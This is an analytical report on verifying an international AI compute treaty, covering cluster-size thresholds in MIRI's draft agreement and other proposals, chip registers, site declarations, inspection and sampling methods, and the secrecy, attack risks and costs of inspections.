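A trained model often gives better answers when it uses more compute to produce them, so developers can substitute inference for training up to a point. Rahman notes that extra inference can have the same effect as extra training, and that the compute a model uses for inference over its lifetime is generally within a factor of ten of the compute used to train it. A developer could therefore match a larger training run with a smaller one and more inference, and a limit on training alone would not cover that extra inference.

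The quantity of inference also determines how many copies of a model can work at once, which matters most if the copies do AI research. Tadepalli models a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress with no new chips and no new human researchers. For this to happen, AI systems must take over research tasks fast enough and get more research out of each unit of compute. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The model leaves out any bottleneck in the compute needed for training and experiments, so it may overstate how easily progress would accelerate. If the model is roughly right, a treaty that froze the construction of large sites would not rule out this acceleration on the chips already installed.

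Running a very large number of copies of an AI model takes a great deal of compute, even after training has come to need little, and much of that compute is in large data centers. This strengthens the case for regulating sites in one respect, because a duty based on a site's capacity, whatever its use, would cover inference without anyone having to prove which jobs the site was running. But inference is easy to spread out, so an owner could run the same number of copies in a hundred modest buildings as on one giant campus.

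A chip register would show how much capacity each owner held across all its buildings, but not who was renting it. Cloud companies already keep this information in their billing records, which Ansari rates as usable for monitoring today. The main gap is that each provider's records cover only its own customers, so a treaty body would have to combine records from several providers to find one customer's total use.

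### What a chip register could add

In the version Rahman describes, owners would have to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap an AI chip. Such a register would be hard to make complete. Buyers had acquired about 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A register that covered 99% of them would still miss about 200,000, enough for two clusters of the size that trained Grok 4. By contrast, a list of the hundred largest sites is short, and outsiders can check much of it from satellite images.

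The two approaches work better together. Inspectors could use the register to see how many chips to expect at each declared facility, and so check whether its declaration is correct. If manufacturers had sold a large number of chips that inspectors could not trace to any declared facility, that would be a reason to look for an undeclared one. The treaty body could do all of this with serial numbers, sales records and visits.

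More ambitious versions would build the tracking into the chip. In one proposal, a chip answers coded challenges from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond would place the chip within 150 km of the server. Other designs would have chips count their own operations, or stop working unless the owner renewed a licence. Ansari reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Nvidia's H100 already has operation counters, but they were designed for finding faults and are accessible through the chip's control software, so Ansari considers them weak against a determined cheat. Purpose-built metering would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips.

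That adds up to between five and a half and eight years. If the compute needed for any of today's capabilities fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would fall by a factor of between 400 and 6,600 in that time, and many of the older chips outside the system might still be running. A plain register needs no new hardware and could start much sooner.

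## How large a cluster must be, and where one facility ends

A treaty that puts duties on sites must define both the size at which the duties begin and what counts as one site, because neither rule works without the other. If the threshold were 1,000 chips and the treaty had no rule about boundaries, an owner could avoid the duties by putting 900 chips in each of two neighbouring buildings.

### Five yardsticks

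The simplest way to measure a cluster's size is to count its chips. Inspectors can do this by walking along the racks, and they can compare their count with sales records. But AI chips differ widely in speed, so a fixed number of chips would allow more computing with every new generation.

A limit in FLOP/s avoids this problem, and speed also determines how long a training run takes. But one chip has several speeds. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s could mean about 101,000 H100s or about 50,500. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report clusters above that speed. DatacenterDynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out that it was unclear which number format counted. Drafters can avoid this ambiguity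 by multiplying the speed by the number of bits. The result, called total processing performance, is about 15,800 for an H100 in either format.

Memory determines how large a model a group of chips can hold, so a treaty that limited only speed would let an owner collect slow chips with a lot of memory. A limit on memory alone would not cover fast chips that have little.

Network bandwidth distinguishes a cluster from a collection of separate chips. But technicians can raise it by changing cables and switches, outsiders cannot see it, and developers need much less of it if their chips exchange results less often.

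Power is the easiest measure of a cluster's size for outsiders to check, because electricity companies meter it and satellites can photograph the equipment that delivers it. But it is only a rough measure of AI computing capacity, since ordinary servers also use power and newer chips do more computation per megawatt.

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 already sets a reporting threshold based on power. Data centers whose installed IT equipment demands at least 500 kilowatts must report their energy performance every year, whatever chips they contain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a rate of about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so 500 kilowatts is enough for roughly 500 H100-equivalents. The directive exists to save energy, and a treaty body would learn little about AI from the reports. But the directive shows that governments are willing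 to require annual reports from private sites far smaller than the largest data centers.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed draft is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

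Under Article IV of the draft, states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Further training of existing models would have a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP, and runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

Article V deals with the places where such training could happen, and it depends on the definition of a "covered chip cluster". A group of AI chips is a covered chip cluster if its combined speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. The speed threshold is 15,824 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, or 253,184 in total processing performance. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives 15,840 because it rounds up the H100's speed. The memory threshold is 1,280 gigabytes, or 80 for each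 of the 16 H100s.

Chips count as networked, and therefore as one cluster, if they meet any one of these tests:

- They are physically in the same place.
- The connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
- Somebody has networked them to perform workloads together.

One standard Nvidia rack of 72 chips is over the limit, and so are three eight-chip H100 servers in one building. Neither the definition nor the exemption in Article V clearly covers a buyer who owns two such servers, which hold exactly 16 chips, because the definition applies to groups above 16 H100-equivalents and the exemption to groups below 16.

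MIRI chose 25 gigabits per second because almost no home or office has an internet connection that fast, while AI hardware normally uses much faster links. For the model of 400 billion numbers described earlier, exchanging a full set of changes would take more than four minutes at that speed, compared with 16 seconds over a standard data center link. This would severely slow ordinary training, but it would hinder methods that exchange results only occasionally less.

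MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) presents the memory limit as a way to close the loophole for training spread over many small groups of chips, each below the speed limit. The draft already prohibited such training, but an inspector who found one group could not easily have shown that it was part of anything larger. Under the memory limit, an owner whose chips match the H100's speed but have twice its memory can keep only eight in a group.

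According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model on unregistered hardware and forces the cheater to use five times as many groups. These figures are rough because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger runs that nobody has tried. It is more certain that the change makes cheating harder, because more groups mean more buildings and more technicians who might reveal the project.

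### What Article V requires

Each state would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities and send a register of them to the coalition's technical body. Inspectors must have access to the sites, and the draft suggests that they be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. A state may not spread its chips over so many places that monitoring becomes impractical, and the technical body can order it to consolidate further. No one may move AI chips until the technical body approves, and the state must give at least 14 days' notice.

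Owners would keep their chips. A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could normally stay where it is, with monitoring equipment added. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move them into a larger declared facility and use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues consider a mild burden because cloud customers already work this way. Groups of chips below the limit could stay outside the system if nobody combines them, rotates them among sites to avoid monitoring, or uses them for prohibited training.

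The technical body's director-general could change the size limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. In the earlier version, a majority of a 15-member council could have kept it in force. The limit probably has to fall as algorithms improve, so under the newer rule either country could leave it out of date by refusing to keep a change.

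### The arithmetic behind 16 chips

The figure of 16 follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run uses 8-bit numbers and achieves half of the H100's peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then deliver:

16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

At that speed, a run takes about 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster of the largest permitted size could therefore train for a week without anyone's approval, but it would have to run without interruption for two years to break the ban. A cluster of 100 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 117 days, and one of 1,000 chips would reach it in less than 12.

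The two-year margin is smaller than it looks, because it is about the same as Rahman's estimate of the longest worthwhile training run under a strict treaty. For a patient violator with 16 chips, the run would therefore be borderline worthwhile.

### The thresholds compared

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements and find that only three set a size for clusters. One is MIRI's. Another, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require licenses for clusters above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and prohibit those above 10¹⁹. The third, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, author of *Keep the Future Human*, sets levels ten times higher.

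The table converts the main thresholds into common units. Where a proposal gives only FLOP/s, the lower number of H100-equivalents assumes 8-bit arithmetic and the higher one 16-bit. The power column uses an approximate figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's multipliers give about 1.2 kilowatts of IT power for an actual H100, while its figures for Colossus 2, which has newer chips, give 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

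| Rule | FLOP/s | H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Data centers of that size or larger, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, declaration and monitoring | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (16-bit) | 16 | 16 kW | no count |
| *A Narrow Path*, licence | 10¹⁷ | 50–100 | 50–100 kW | at least 10,000–30,000 |
| EU energy reporting | none | about 500 | 500 kW | 1,300–30,000 |
| Aguirre, licence | 10¹⁸ | 500–1,000 | 0.5–1 MW | 1,300–30,000 |
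| *A Narrow Path*, maximum | 10¹⁹ | 5,000–10,000 | 5–10 MW | at least 335–1,325 |
| Aguirre, maximum | 10²⁰ | 50,000–100,000 | 50–100 MW | perhaps 100–300 |
| Executive Order 14110, report | 10²⁰ | 50,000–100,000 | 50–100 MW | perhaps 100–300 |

Koopmanschap and Barten take most of the site counts from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, who estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centers drew more than 10 megawatts (a 70% interval) and that 10,000 to 30,000 drew more than 0.1 megawatts. Nobody has estimated the number above one megawatt, so the table can only show it as somewhere between those figures. The counts include every kind of data center, not only those used for AI, but they leave out many corporate and Chinese sites and everything companies have built since the study.

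The figure in the last two rows is a rough extrapolation from Epoch AI's database, whose 99 sites averaged about 160 megawatts of IT power in November 2026. The database doesn't cover roughly 55% of the world's AI computing capacity. If that capacity were in similar sites, there would be a total of about 220. Some of it is in smaller sites, and the coverage estimate is uncertain.

The IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. A threshold near 10 megawatts would give an AI treaty body about as many facilities to monitor. A threshold of 0.1 megawatts could multiply that number by 14 to 43, and MIRI's limit is lower still. MIRI would move small clusters into fewer buildings so that its inspectors had fewer places to visit, but someone would first have to find all the clusters.

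MIRI has the lowest cluster limit, yet a cluster just below it could break the accompanying training ban soonest, because that ban starts at a thousandth of the compute that *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would allow. Both of those proposals would license training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibit those above 10²⁷. Running at peak speed, a cluster just small enough to need no licence would take 32 years to reach the prohibited level under Aguirre's proposal and 317 years under *A Narrow Path*, while sixteen H100s would reach MIRI's prohibited level in one year.

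The training limits are not fully comparable either. Aguirre also counts the computation used to produce a model's training data, including computation by other AI models. A run that developers would call 10²⁶ FLOP could be larger by his count.

### Whether 16 chips is too low

One objection to MIRI's limit is that models needing far more than 16 chips to train already exist and have not caused a catastrophe. Sixteen H100s running at half of peak speed would need a thousand years to do the computation used to train Grok 4, and they lack the memory for a model of that kind. The burden of the limit would fall on people who have nothing to do with frontier AI, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a university department or a small company can afford.

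Scher and colleagues would answer that Grok 4 is the wrong target, because they want to stop training at 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a little below the 3 × 10²⁴ that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think a limit set too high would do far more damage than one set too low. Better algorithms would also make models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable over time, so they want a margin. The draft bans much of the research that would reduce this margin, and they consider 16 chips plausibly sufficient only with that ban.

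Their other reasons are practical. Very few private individuals own more than 16 H100s, and keeping a few old game consoles would not put anyone over the limit. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. They judge that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but that it is unclear whether authorities could find those with 1,000, and that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They expect even 16 to be a challenge, but allow that the limit might have to drop to eight, the number that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats as clearly safe.

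These reasons hold together if one accepts the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who would put the ban higher can raise the cluster limit in proportion and keep the same two-year margin:

| Ban on training above | Cluster limit for a two-year margin |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 160 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,600 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 16,000 |

The underlying disagreement is therefore about how much training is dangerous, and the 16-chip threshold follows from one cautious answer. A treaty that aimed only to monitor the largest developers would not need such a low threshold. The proportion does not account for training split across clusters, however. Someone evading the treaty by combining groups of 1,600 chips would need only a hundredth as many groups as someone limited to groups of 16.

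### Declaring the largest clusters first

States would not have to declare everything at once. In their notes on Article V, Scher and colleagues suggest that a treaty could cover data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. An appendix sets out a fuller schedule with different dates:

| Deadline for monitoring | Clusters above | Time for a cluster of that size to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
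|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | 1,000 | 12 days |
| Day 100 | 100 | 117 days |
| Year 2 | 16 | 2 years |

The large clusters come first because they could be used to break the training ban fastest and are easiest to find. They also contain most of the chips, so on this schedule the authorities would be monitoring the majority of the world's AI chips within days, although most clusters would not yet be listed.

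The schedule leaves gaps, but a cheat could gain little from them. A cluster of just under 1,000 H100-equivalents could escape monitoring until Day 100 and would need only 12 days for a prohibited run. At half of peak speed, a cluster just under any of the schedule's limits could do between 6 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP before its deadline, about twice the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025. The single 120-day deadline in Article V leaves a larger gap, because a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could do about 10²⁷ FLOP in that time. The training ban would already apply to that site, but inspectors might not yet be there to enforce it.

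Scher and colleagues acknowledge that staging declarations would give states more time to hide chips and set up secret data centers. They see a precedent in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because other states could not reliably detect them. That precedent supports limiting duties to what states can verify. But the first limit on the size of underground tests came only in 1974, in a separate treaty. A treaty with staged declarations should therefore include the dates for later stages from the start.

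### Where one facility ends

Large AI sites often have several buildings, so the first boundary problem is whether to count their chips together. MIRI's test of physical co-location does not define "co-located". In its example, three servers in one building qualify, but the example does not settle whether servers in different buildings on one campus would. When one operator runs several buildings on a large campus, the treaty should add up all their chips, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention treats plants under one operational control as one site. Article V also forbids states from splitting up a cluster to escape the definition, though a violation would be hard to prove if the owner had planned separate buildings from the start.

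The same rule works badly with a low limit. Four laboratories on one university campus might have eight H100s each, or 32 in total, with no plan to use them together. A commercial data center may also contain several small tenants, each below the limit. A treaty with a limit of 16 could reasonably count all the chips in one building together and add those in other buildings only if the buildings share a fast network or a single operator. With a limit of 10,000, small owners like these would seldom matter.

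Two campuses joined by fibre raise the opposite problem. Executive Order 14110 covered machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and connected at more than 100 gigabits per second (Federal Register, 2023). Two campuses with 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s each would have stayed below the limit even if their owner had used them as one machine. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the American law firm Fenwick, warned that developers might train leading models across several sites without triggering such rules. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone could learn how much this gap would matter in practice.

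MIRI's definition joins the two campuses, but it may join too many other sites as well. Data centers commonly have outside connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, so the definition, read literally, could make a cloud company's sites around the world a single cluster. This does no harm in MIRI's own draft, which covers each large site anyway and doesn't limit a cluster's total size. It would be a serious defect in a treaty like *A Narrow Path*, which makes clusters above a maximum size illegal. Such a treaty would do better to treat each campus as a separate declared facility and add the campuses together only if the operator can run one job across them. Inspectors would then need to see the network equipment and job records, because a cable between campuses is very weak evidence that the operator can do this.

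AI chips often stand in the same halls as ordinary servers. Under Article V, states agree to try to keep the two apart, except for machines that support the AI chips, because mixing them makes it harder to verify what the chips are doing. The provision is modeled on the 1991 START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites so that each side could monitor the other's missiles more easily. Scher and colleagues are tentative about the provision, noting that mixed data centers are common and that separating the machines could cost more than it saves.

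For a mixed site, it matters a lot whether the threshold measures total power or only AI chips. A 20-megawatt data center in which AI chips use one megawatt would be well above a 10-megawatt limit but would contain only about 1,000 H100-equivalents. The treaty should count only the AI chips towards the threshold but still let inspectors check the rest of the hall, since an owner could otherwise put extra AI chips in the ordinary racks. The treaty would also need to define an AI chip. Scher and colleagues admit that there is no sharp line between AI chips and other advanced processors. They would count any hardware that somebody could configure to train or run AI, which may include some scientific supercomputers.

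A cluster inside a military base is still a covered cluster under MIRI's draft. The technical body could use different methods there, with more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security. Scher and colleagues expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to resist any monitoring, and they worry that special treatment could make the agreement look unfair. A full exemption would be worse, because a government could escape its duties by turning a data center into a military site. The EU's energy directive exempts sites that serve only defence, but the risk there is smaller because a state gains little by hiding its electricity use. A better solution is to draw the boundary around the building that holds the cluster, excluding the rest of the base, and to keep its location confidential. START I is a precedent for this too, because the two sides exchanged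 coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons under a classified agreement.

The last case is a finished site that its owner has switched off. If the threshold depended on the electricity a site actually uses, the site would drop off the list, and its owner could quickly restart it. MIRI's definition depends on what the chips can do, so the site stays on the list. Broken and surplus chips also count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. As a safeguard, the draft requires operators to shut down any chips that inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors must then keep checking that those chips stay off.

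Chips in storage count too. Article V would require a state to declare a warehouse with twenty boxed H100s, because it holds more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place. A finished data center with power and cooling but no chips is not a covered cluster, however large it is. It would become one only when the chips arrived, and the technical body might first learn of it from the 14 days' notice of their transfer.

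## What a declaration would contain and how inspectors would check it

A state that declares a site has to describe it in enough detail for inspectors to catch a false statement. The register in MIRI's draft would list each covered cluster's location, the type and quantity of its AI chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Scher and colleagues would have states update it at least every 90 days. With this register, inspectors could count chips, but they would not know who has to let them in or whether the state left out a hall in the building.

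The nuclear rules cover some of what is missing. Under INFCIRC/153, a state gives the IAEA "design information" about each facility, including its purpose, capacity, location and layout of main equipment. Inspectors may then visit to confirm that the facility matches the description, a step called design information verification. The IAEA also uses the information to choose where inspectors will take measurements and install cameras.

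Consider an invented site with 50 MW of IT power. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, so this site could run about 38,400 of them. If a treaty combined MIRI's register with design information of the nuclear kind, the declaration might have eight entries:

| Entry | What the state declares | What inspectors can test |
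|---|---|---|
| Location | Coordinates and a map of the boundary | Whether satellite images show buildings missing from the map |
| Owner | Company A owns the building and the chips | Whether the manufacturer's sales records show the same buyer and number of chips |
| Operator | Company B runs the site and names a contact | Whether Company B can open every room and produce the site's records |
| AI chips | 38,400 H100s, with serial numbers, in 4,800 servers of eight | Whether these chips are there, and no others |
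| Power capacity | 50 MW of IT power, 70 MW of facility power | Whether the substation, cooling equipment and meters fit the declared chips |
| Network layout | Four halls, each a separate cluster of 9,600 chips | Whether cables join the halls to each other or to another site |
| Floor plan | Four halls, a storeroom, offices and plant rooms | Whether the building has rooms that are not on the plan |
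| Permitted uses | Inference only | Very little during a visit, though later checks of use need something to compare with |

Inspectors can check the entries against each other. The number of chips implies a certain power draw, the power draw implies a certain cooling load, and the floor plan must have room for all the equipment. An operator who wanted to leave out a hall would have to falsify several entries so that they still matched.

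### Checking the invented site

On the first visit, inspectors would verify the design. They would walk through every room with the floor plan, compare the building's outside dimensions with the space inside, and follow the power cables and coolant pipes from the plant rooms to the halls. A hidden hall needs electricity and cooling, so a cable or pipe that leads somewhere not shown on the plan would be a good clue that one exists. Verification would be easier if inspectors were told about the project before construction, and they would have to repeat it after any major building work.

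Inspectors could also compare the site's electricity use with the amount that the declared chips should draw, a method called power accounting. The method is rather coarse, since an error of 1% at this site is 500 kilowatts, enough for 385 undeclared H100s. Chips also rarely run at full power all the time. If the declared chips usually drew 80% of their maximum, the operator could use the remaining 10 MW for about 7,700 hidden ones without exceeding the declared capacity. Scher and Thiergart add that the method is difficult at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary servers. Power accounting could therefore reveal a large hidden hall, but inspectors would still need to count the chips.

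Inspectors can count 4,800 servers by walking along the racks, but they have to open a server to confirm that it holds eight chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking a random sample. Suppose the operator has secretly removed the chips from 1% of the servers, or 384 chips in all. Inspectors who opened 300 servers at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one empty server. At 20 minutes per server, five teams could finish in two and a half working days.

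Sampling saves little work if inspectors must detect small losses. Two empty servers would mean 16 missing chips, which equals MIRI's limit. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, inspectors would have to open about 3,700 of the 4,800 servers, which would take the same five teams 31 working days. A treaty's threshold thus affects the work at the largest sites as well as the number of small sites that inspectors must visit.

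Inspectors would read serial numbers too, in case the operator had replaced working H100s with broken or weaker chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers would not stop a determined cheat. A secret key inside each chip would identify it more securely, since the chip could use the key to answer a coded challenge without revealing it. Many AI chips already have something like this, but it is unclear whether it would withstand a government with physical access to the hardware.

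A count is only accurate on the day inspectors make it. Afterwards, they would rely on cameras to see whether anyone adds or removes servers and on seals to see whether anyone opens them. The IAEA uses over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals worldwide, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. Sealing every server at the invented site would take 4,800 seals, and technicians would soon have to break many of them to make repairs. Hardware caused about 78% of the 419 interruptions when Meta trained Llama 3.1. At the same rate, the invented site would have about 14 hardware failures a day, some of which technicians could fix only by opening a sealed server. Inspectors would do better to seal things that people rarely open, such as a store of spare chips, and to use cameras and searches at the exits for everything else. Guards would have to search people as well as trucks, because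 a single chip fits in a backpack.

A year later, the operator replaces the H100s in one hall with newer chips. If these use 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the ratio at Colossus 2, the hall still draws 12.5 MW, but its capacity rises from 9,600 to nearly 15,000 H100-equivalents. The power entry would not change, so the annual update has to give the new chip type. An annual update would also leave the old capacity figure in place for months, which is a good reason to prefer MIRI's 90 days.

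The operator has sold the old H100s to another declared facility. Inspectors there expect 9,600 chips but count 9,520. Someone should be able to account for each of the missing 80. The missing serial numbers identify the ten servers involved, and shipping papers and exit camera recordings lead inspectors to a repair firm. The firm still has 64 of the chips and says it scrapped the other 16. Under MIRI's draft, those 16 would still count as working chips because nobody from the technical body certified their destruction, so the state's declaration would be incorrect even if the operator had been honest.

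How much this matters depends on the treaty. Eighty H100s running at half of peak speed would take about five months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI would ban training. An unexplained loss of that size would be serious under MIRI's rules, but it would be trivial if the treaty covered only clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents. The treaty should specify in advance how many missing chips justify a further inspection, or governments will argue about it each time.

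### How ready the checks are

Physical inspection is possible now, in Ansari's assessment, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart estimate how long it would take to design and introduce particular measures:

| Measure | Mainly checks | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | Site | High | Under 1 year |
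| Chip count using unique identifiers | Site | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of the perimeter and exits | Site | High | Under 2 years |
| Secure chip identities | Site | High | 1–3 years |
| Seals and other means of revealing tampering | Site | High | 1–5 years |
| Sensors for power draw and network traffic | Use | High | 1–3 years |
| Re-running parts of declared jobs | Use | Medium | 1–5 years |
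| Tamper-proof monitoring devices attached to chips | Use | Medium | 2–5 years |

"High" means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means that some innovation is necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve it in a year. All the time estimates assume that governments worldwide act with the urgency of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. The order of the measures is probably more reliable than the number of years.

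Article VII of MIRI's draft would require continuous verification at every declared facility and let the technical body choose the methods. The methods it lists include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, sensors, mechanisms on the chips, and re-running declared jobs. Scher and colleagues think current chips are too insecure for remote monitoring, so inspectors would have to stay at the site or make sure the chips are off. They hope that once better mechanisms exist, technicians could add them to existing chips within one to two years, provided that a register already shows where the chips are.

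Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concentrate on the use of thousands of chips over several months. They propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

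The last three layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, but a cheat could probably get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that depend on people would also help inspectors check a site, because the technicians who installed a hidden rack would know about it. The value of these layers depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

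Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar assessment in *Verification for International AI Governance*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They think states could not verify rules on data center computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Monitoring devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. New mechanisms inside the chips would take years to spread, and rival states would find it hard to prove that nobody had hidden something else in the design. Both schemes in the paper begin with joint inspection and continuous monitoring of the hardware, so they depend on a working site check.

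The four works broadly agree that site inspections could start soon and that checks on computation need more research. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Aaron Scher co-wrote three of them and Miles Brundage co-wrote two.

Checking how chips are used is harder because the same chips, in the same racks, can serve customers or train a prohibited model. Power draw and network traffic give some clues, but Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise training as inference if it accepted, for example, a 20% loss of speed. A stronger check is to re-run part of a declared job in a data center that both sides trust and compare the results. The operator would have to hand over its code and model, which may be among a government's most sensitive secrets. Scher and Thiergart see more immediate promise in dividing a site into groups of perhaps 128 chips and making the links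 between groups too slow for ordinary training. Inspectors could confirm this with visits and cameras, without seeing any code, but the limit would become less effective as developers learned to train over slow links.

### Who would send the inspectors

Past treaties with more than two members used inspectors from an institution more often than bilateral treaties did. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares treaties using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases, and an institution supplied the inspectors in 4.9%. In treaties with more members, an institution supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of cases.

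The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for mutual inspection. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. According to Scher and colleagues, the inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles but could not enter the factories. The same arrangement at a data center could detect chips leaving but could not establish how many were there originally. MIRI's draft provides for both a technical body to coordinate inspections and separate verification by the United States and China.

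Institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring, using sources such as power-grid data and chip export records, and send inspectors when something looks wrong or for routine visits to the most important sites. That is plausible for an established system, but inspectors would have to count the chips first, because a camera can only show changes from a known starting point. The percentages also describe what treaties provided for, not whether inspections caught violations, and with only 99 mechanisms, a few unusual treaties could shift them.

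The database contains ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, such as satellites, and seven that forbid concealment. All of them come from bilateral treaties. An AI treaty with many members should probably include both kinds, because a state could otherwise make a site harder to recognise by covering its cooling equipment.

### Secrets, attacks and cost

Companies would object that inspectors might learn trade secrets or see customers' data. This objection is weaker for checks of a site than for checks of how its chips are used, because inspectors can count chips without reading customers' files. Inspectors could still learn how a company connects its chips, and a dishonest one could plant a listening device. Operators could reduce the risk by showing network drawings only on the premises and pointing the cameras at the racks. Baker and colleagues propose that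 states thoroughly vet any monitoring equipment and limit what it can do. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI sites away from sensitive military equipment, so that future inspectors see less of it.

Cryptography could protect the details of the declaration. Harack and colleagues describe "cryptographic commitments", short strings computed from a piece of data. The string does not reveal the data, but the data's owner can later use it to prove that the data has not changed. An operator could submit one string for each server instead of a full list of serial numbers. When inspectors chose a server at random, the operator would reveal its eight serial numbers, which would not match the string if anyone had altered them. Inspectors would still need to know the total number of chips, since the treaty's threshold depends on it. A company would therefore have to disclose its computing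 capacity to the treaty body and trust that body not to tell its rivals.

A list of sites could also help an attacker, although recent strikes show that attackers can hit data centers that no AI treaty has listed. In early March 2026, drones directly hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*. Amazon's sites in the two countries were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes such sites as a vulnerability exposed by Iran's strategy of inflicting economic pain. Satellites can already find the largest sites, so a list would reveal more about the smaller ones. Floor plans would help a saboteur at sites of any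 size.

In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues say that consolidating chips would make it easier for other parties to disable a state's chips if it persistently violated the agreement, which they consider an advantage. A government that distrusted the coalition could therefore reasonably see the register as a list of targets.

The treaty body could keep coordinates confidential, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under START I, and leave the floor plans at the sites. The treaty could also forbid attacks on declared facilities. India and Pakistan have such an agreement for their nuclear installations and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. Such a promise would not restrain a state outside the treaty or one prepared to break it. For armed forces, Harack and colleagues suggest research into how to verify containerized data centers that their owners could move to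 undisclosed places. Moving them would make them harder to attack, but inspectors would lose the advantage of a fixed site.

The cost of inspections depends mostly on how much time inspectors spend at each site. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Keeping two inspectors at the invented site day and night would take about ten people and up to $1.3 million a year in pay. The site itself would cost about $1.9 billion at Colossus 2's cost per megawatt, so the inspectors' pay would be small in comparison.

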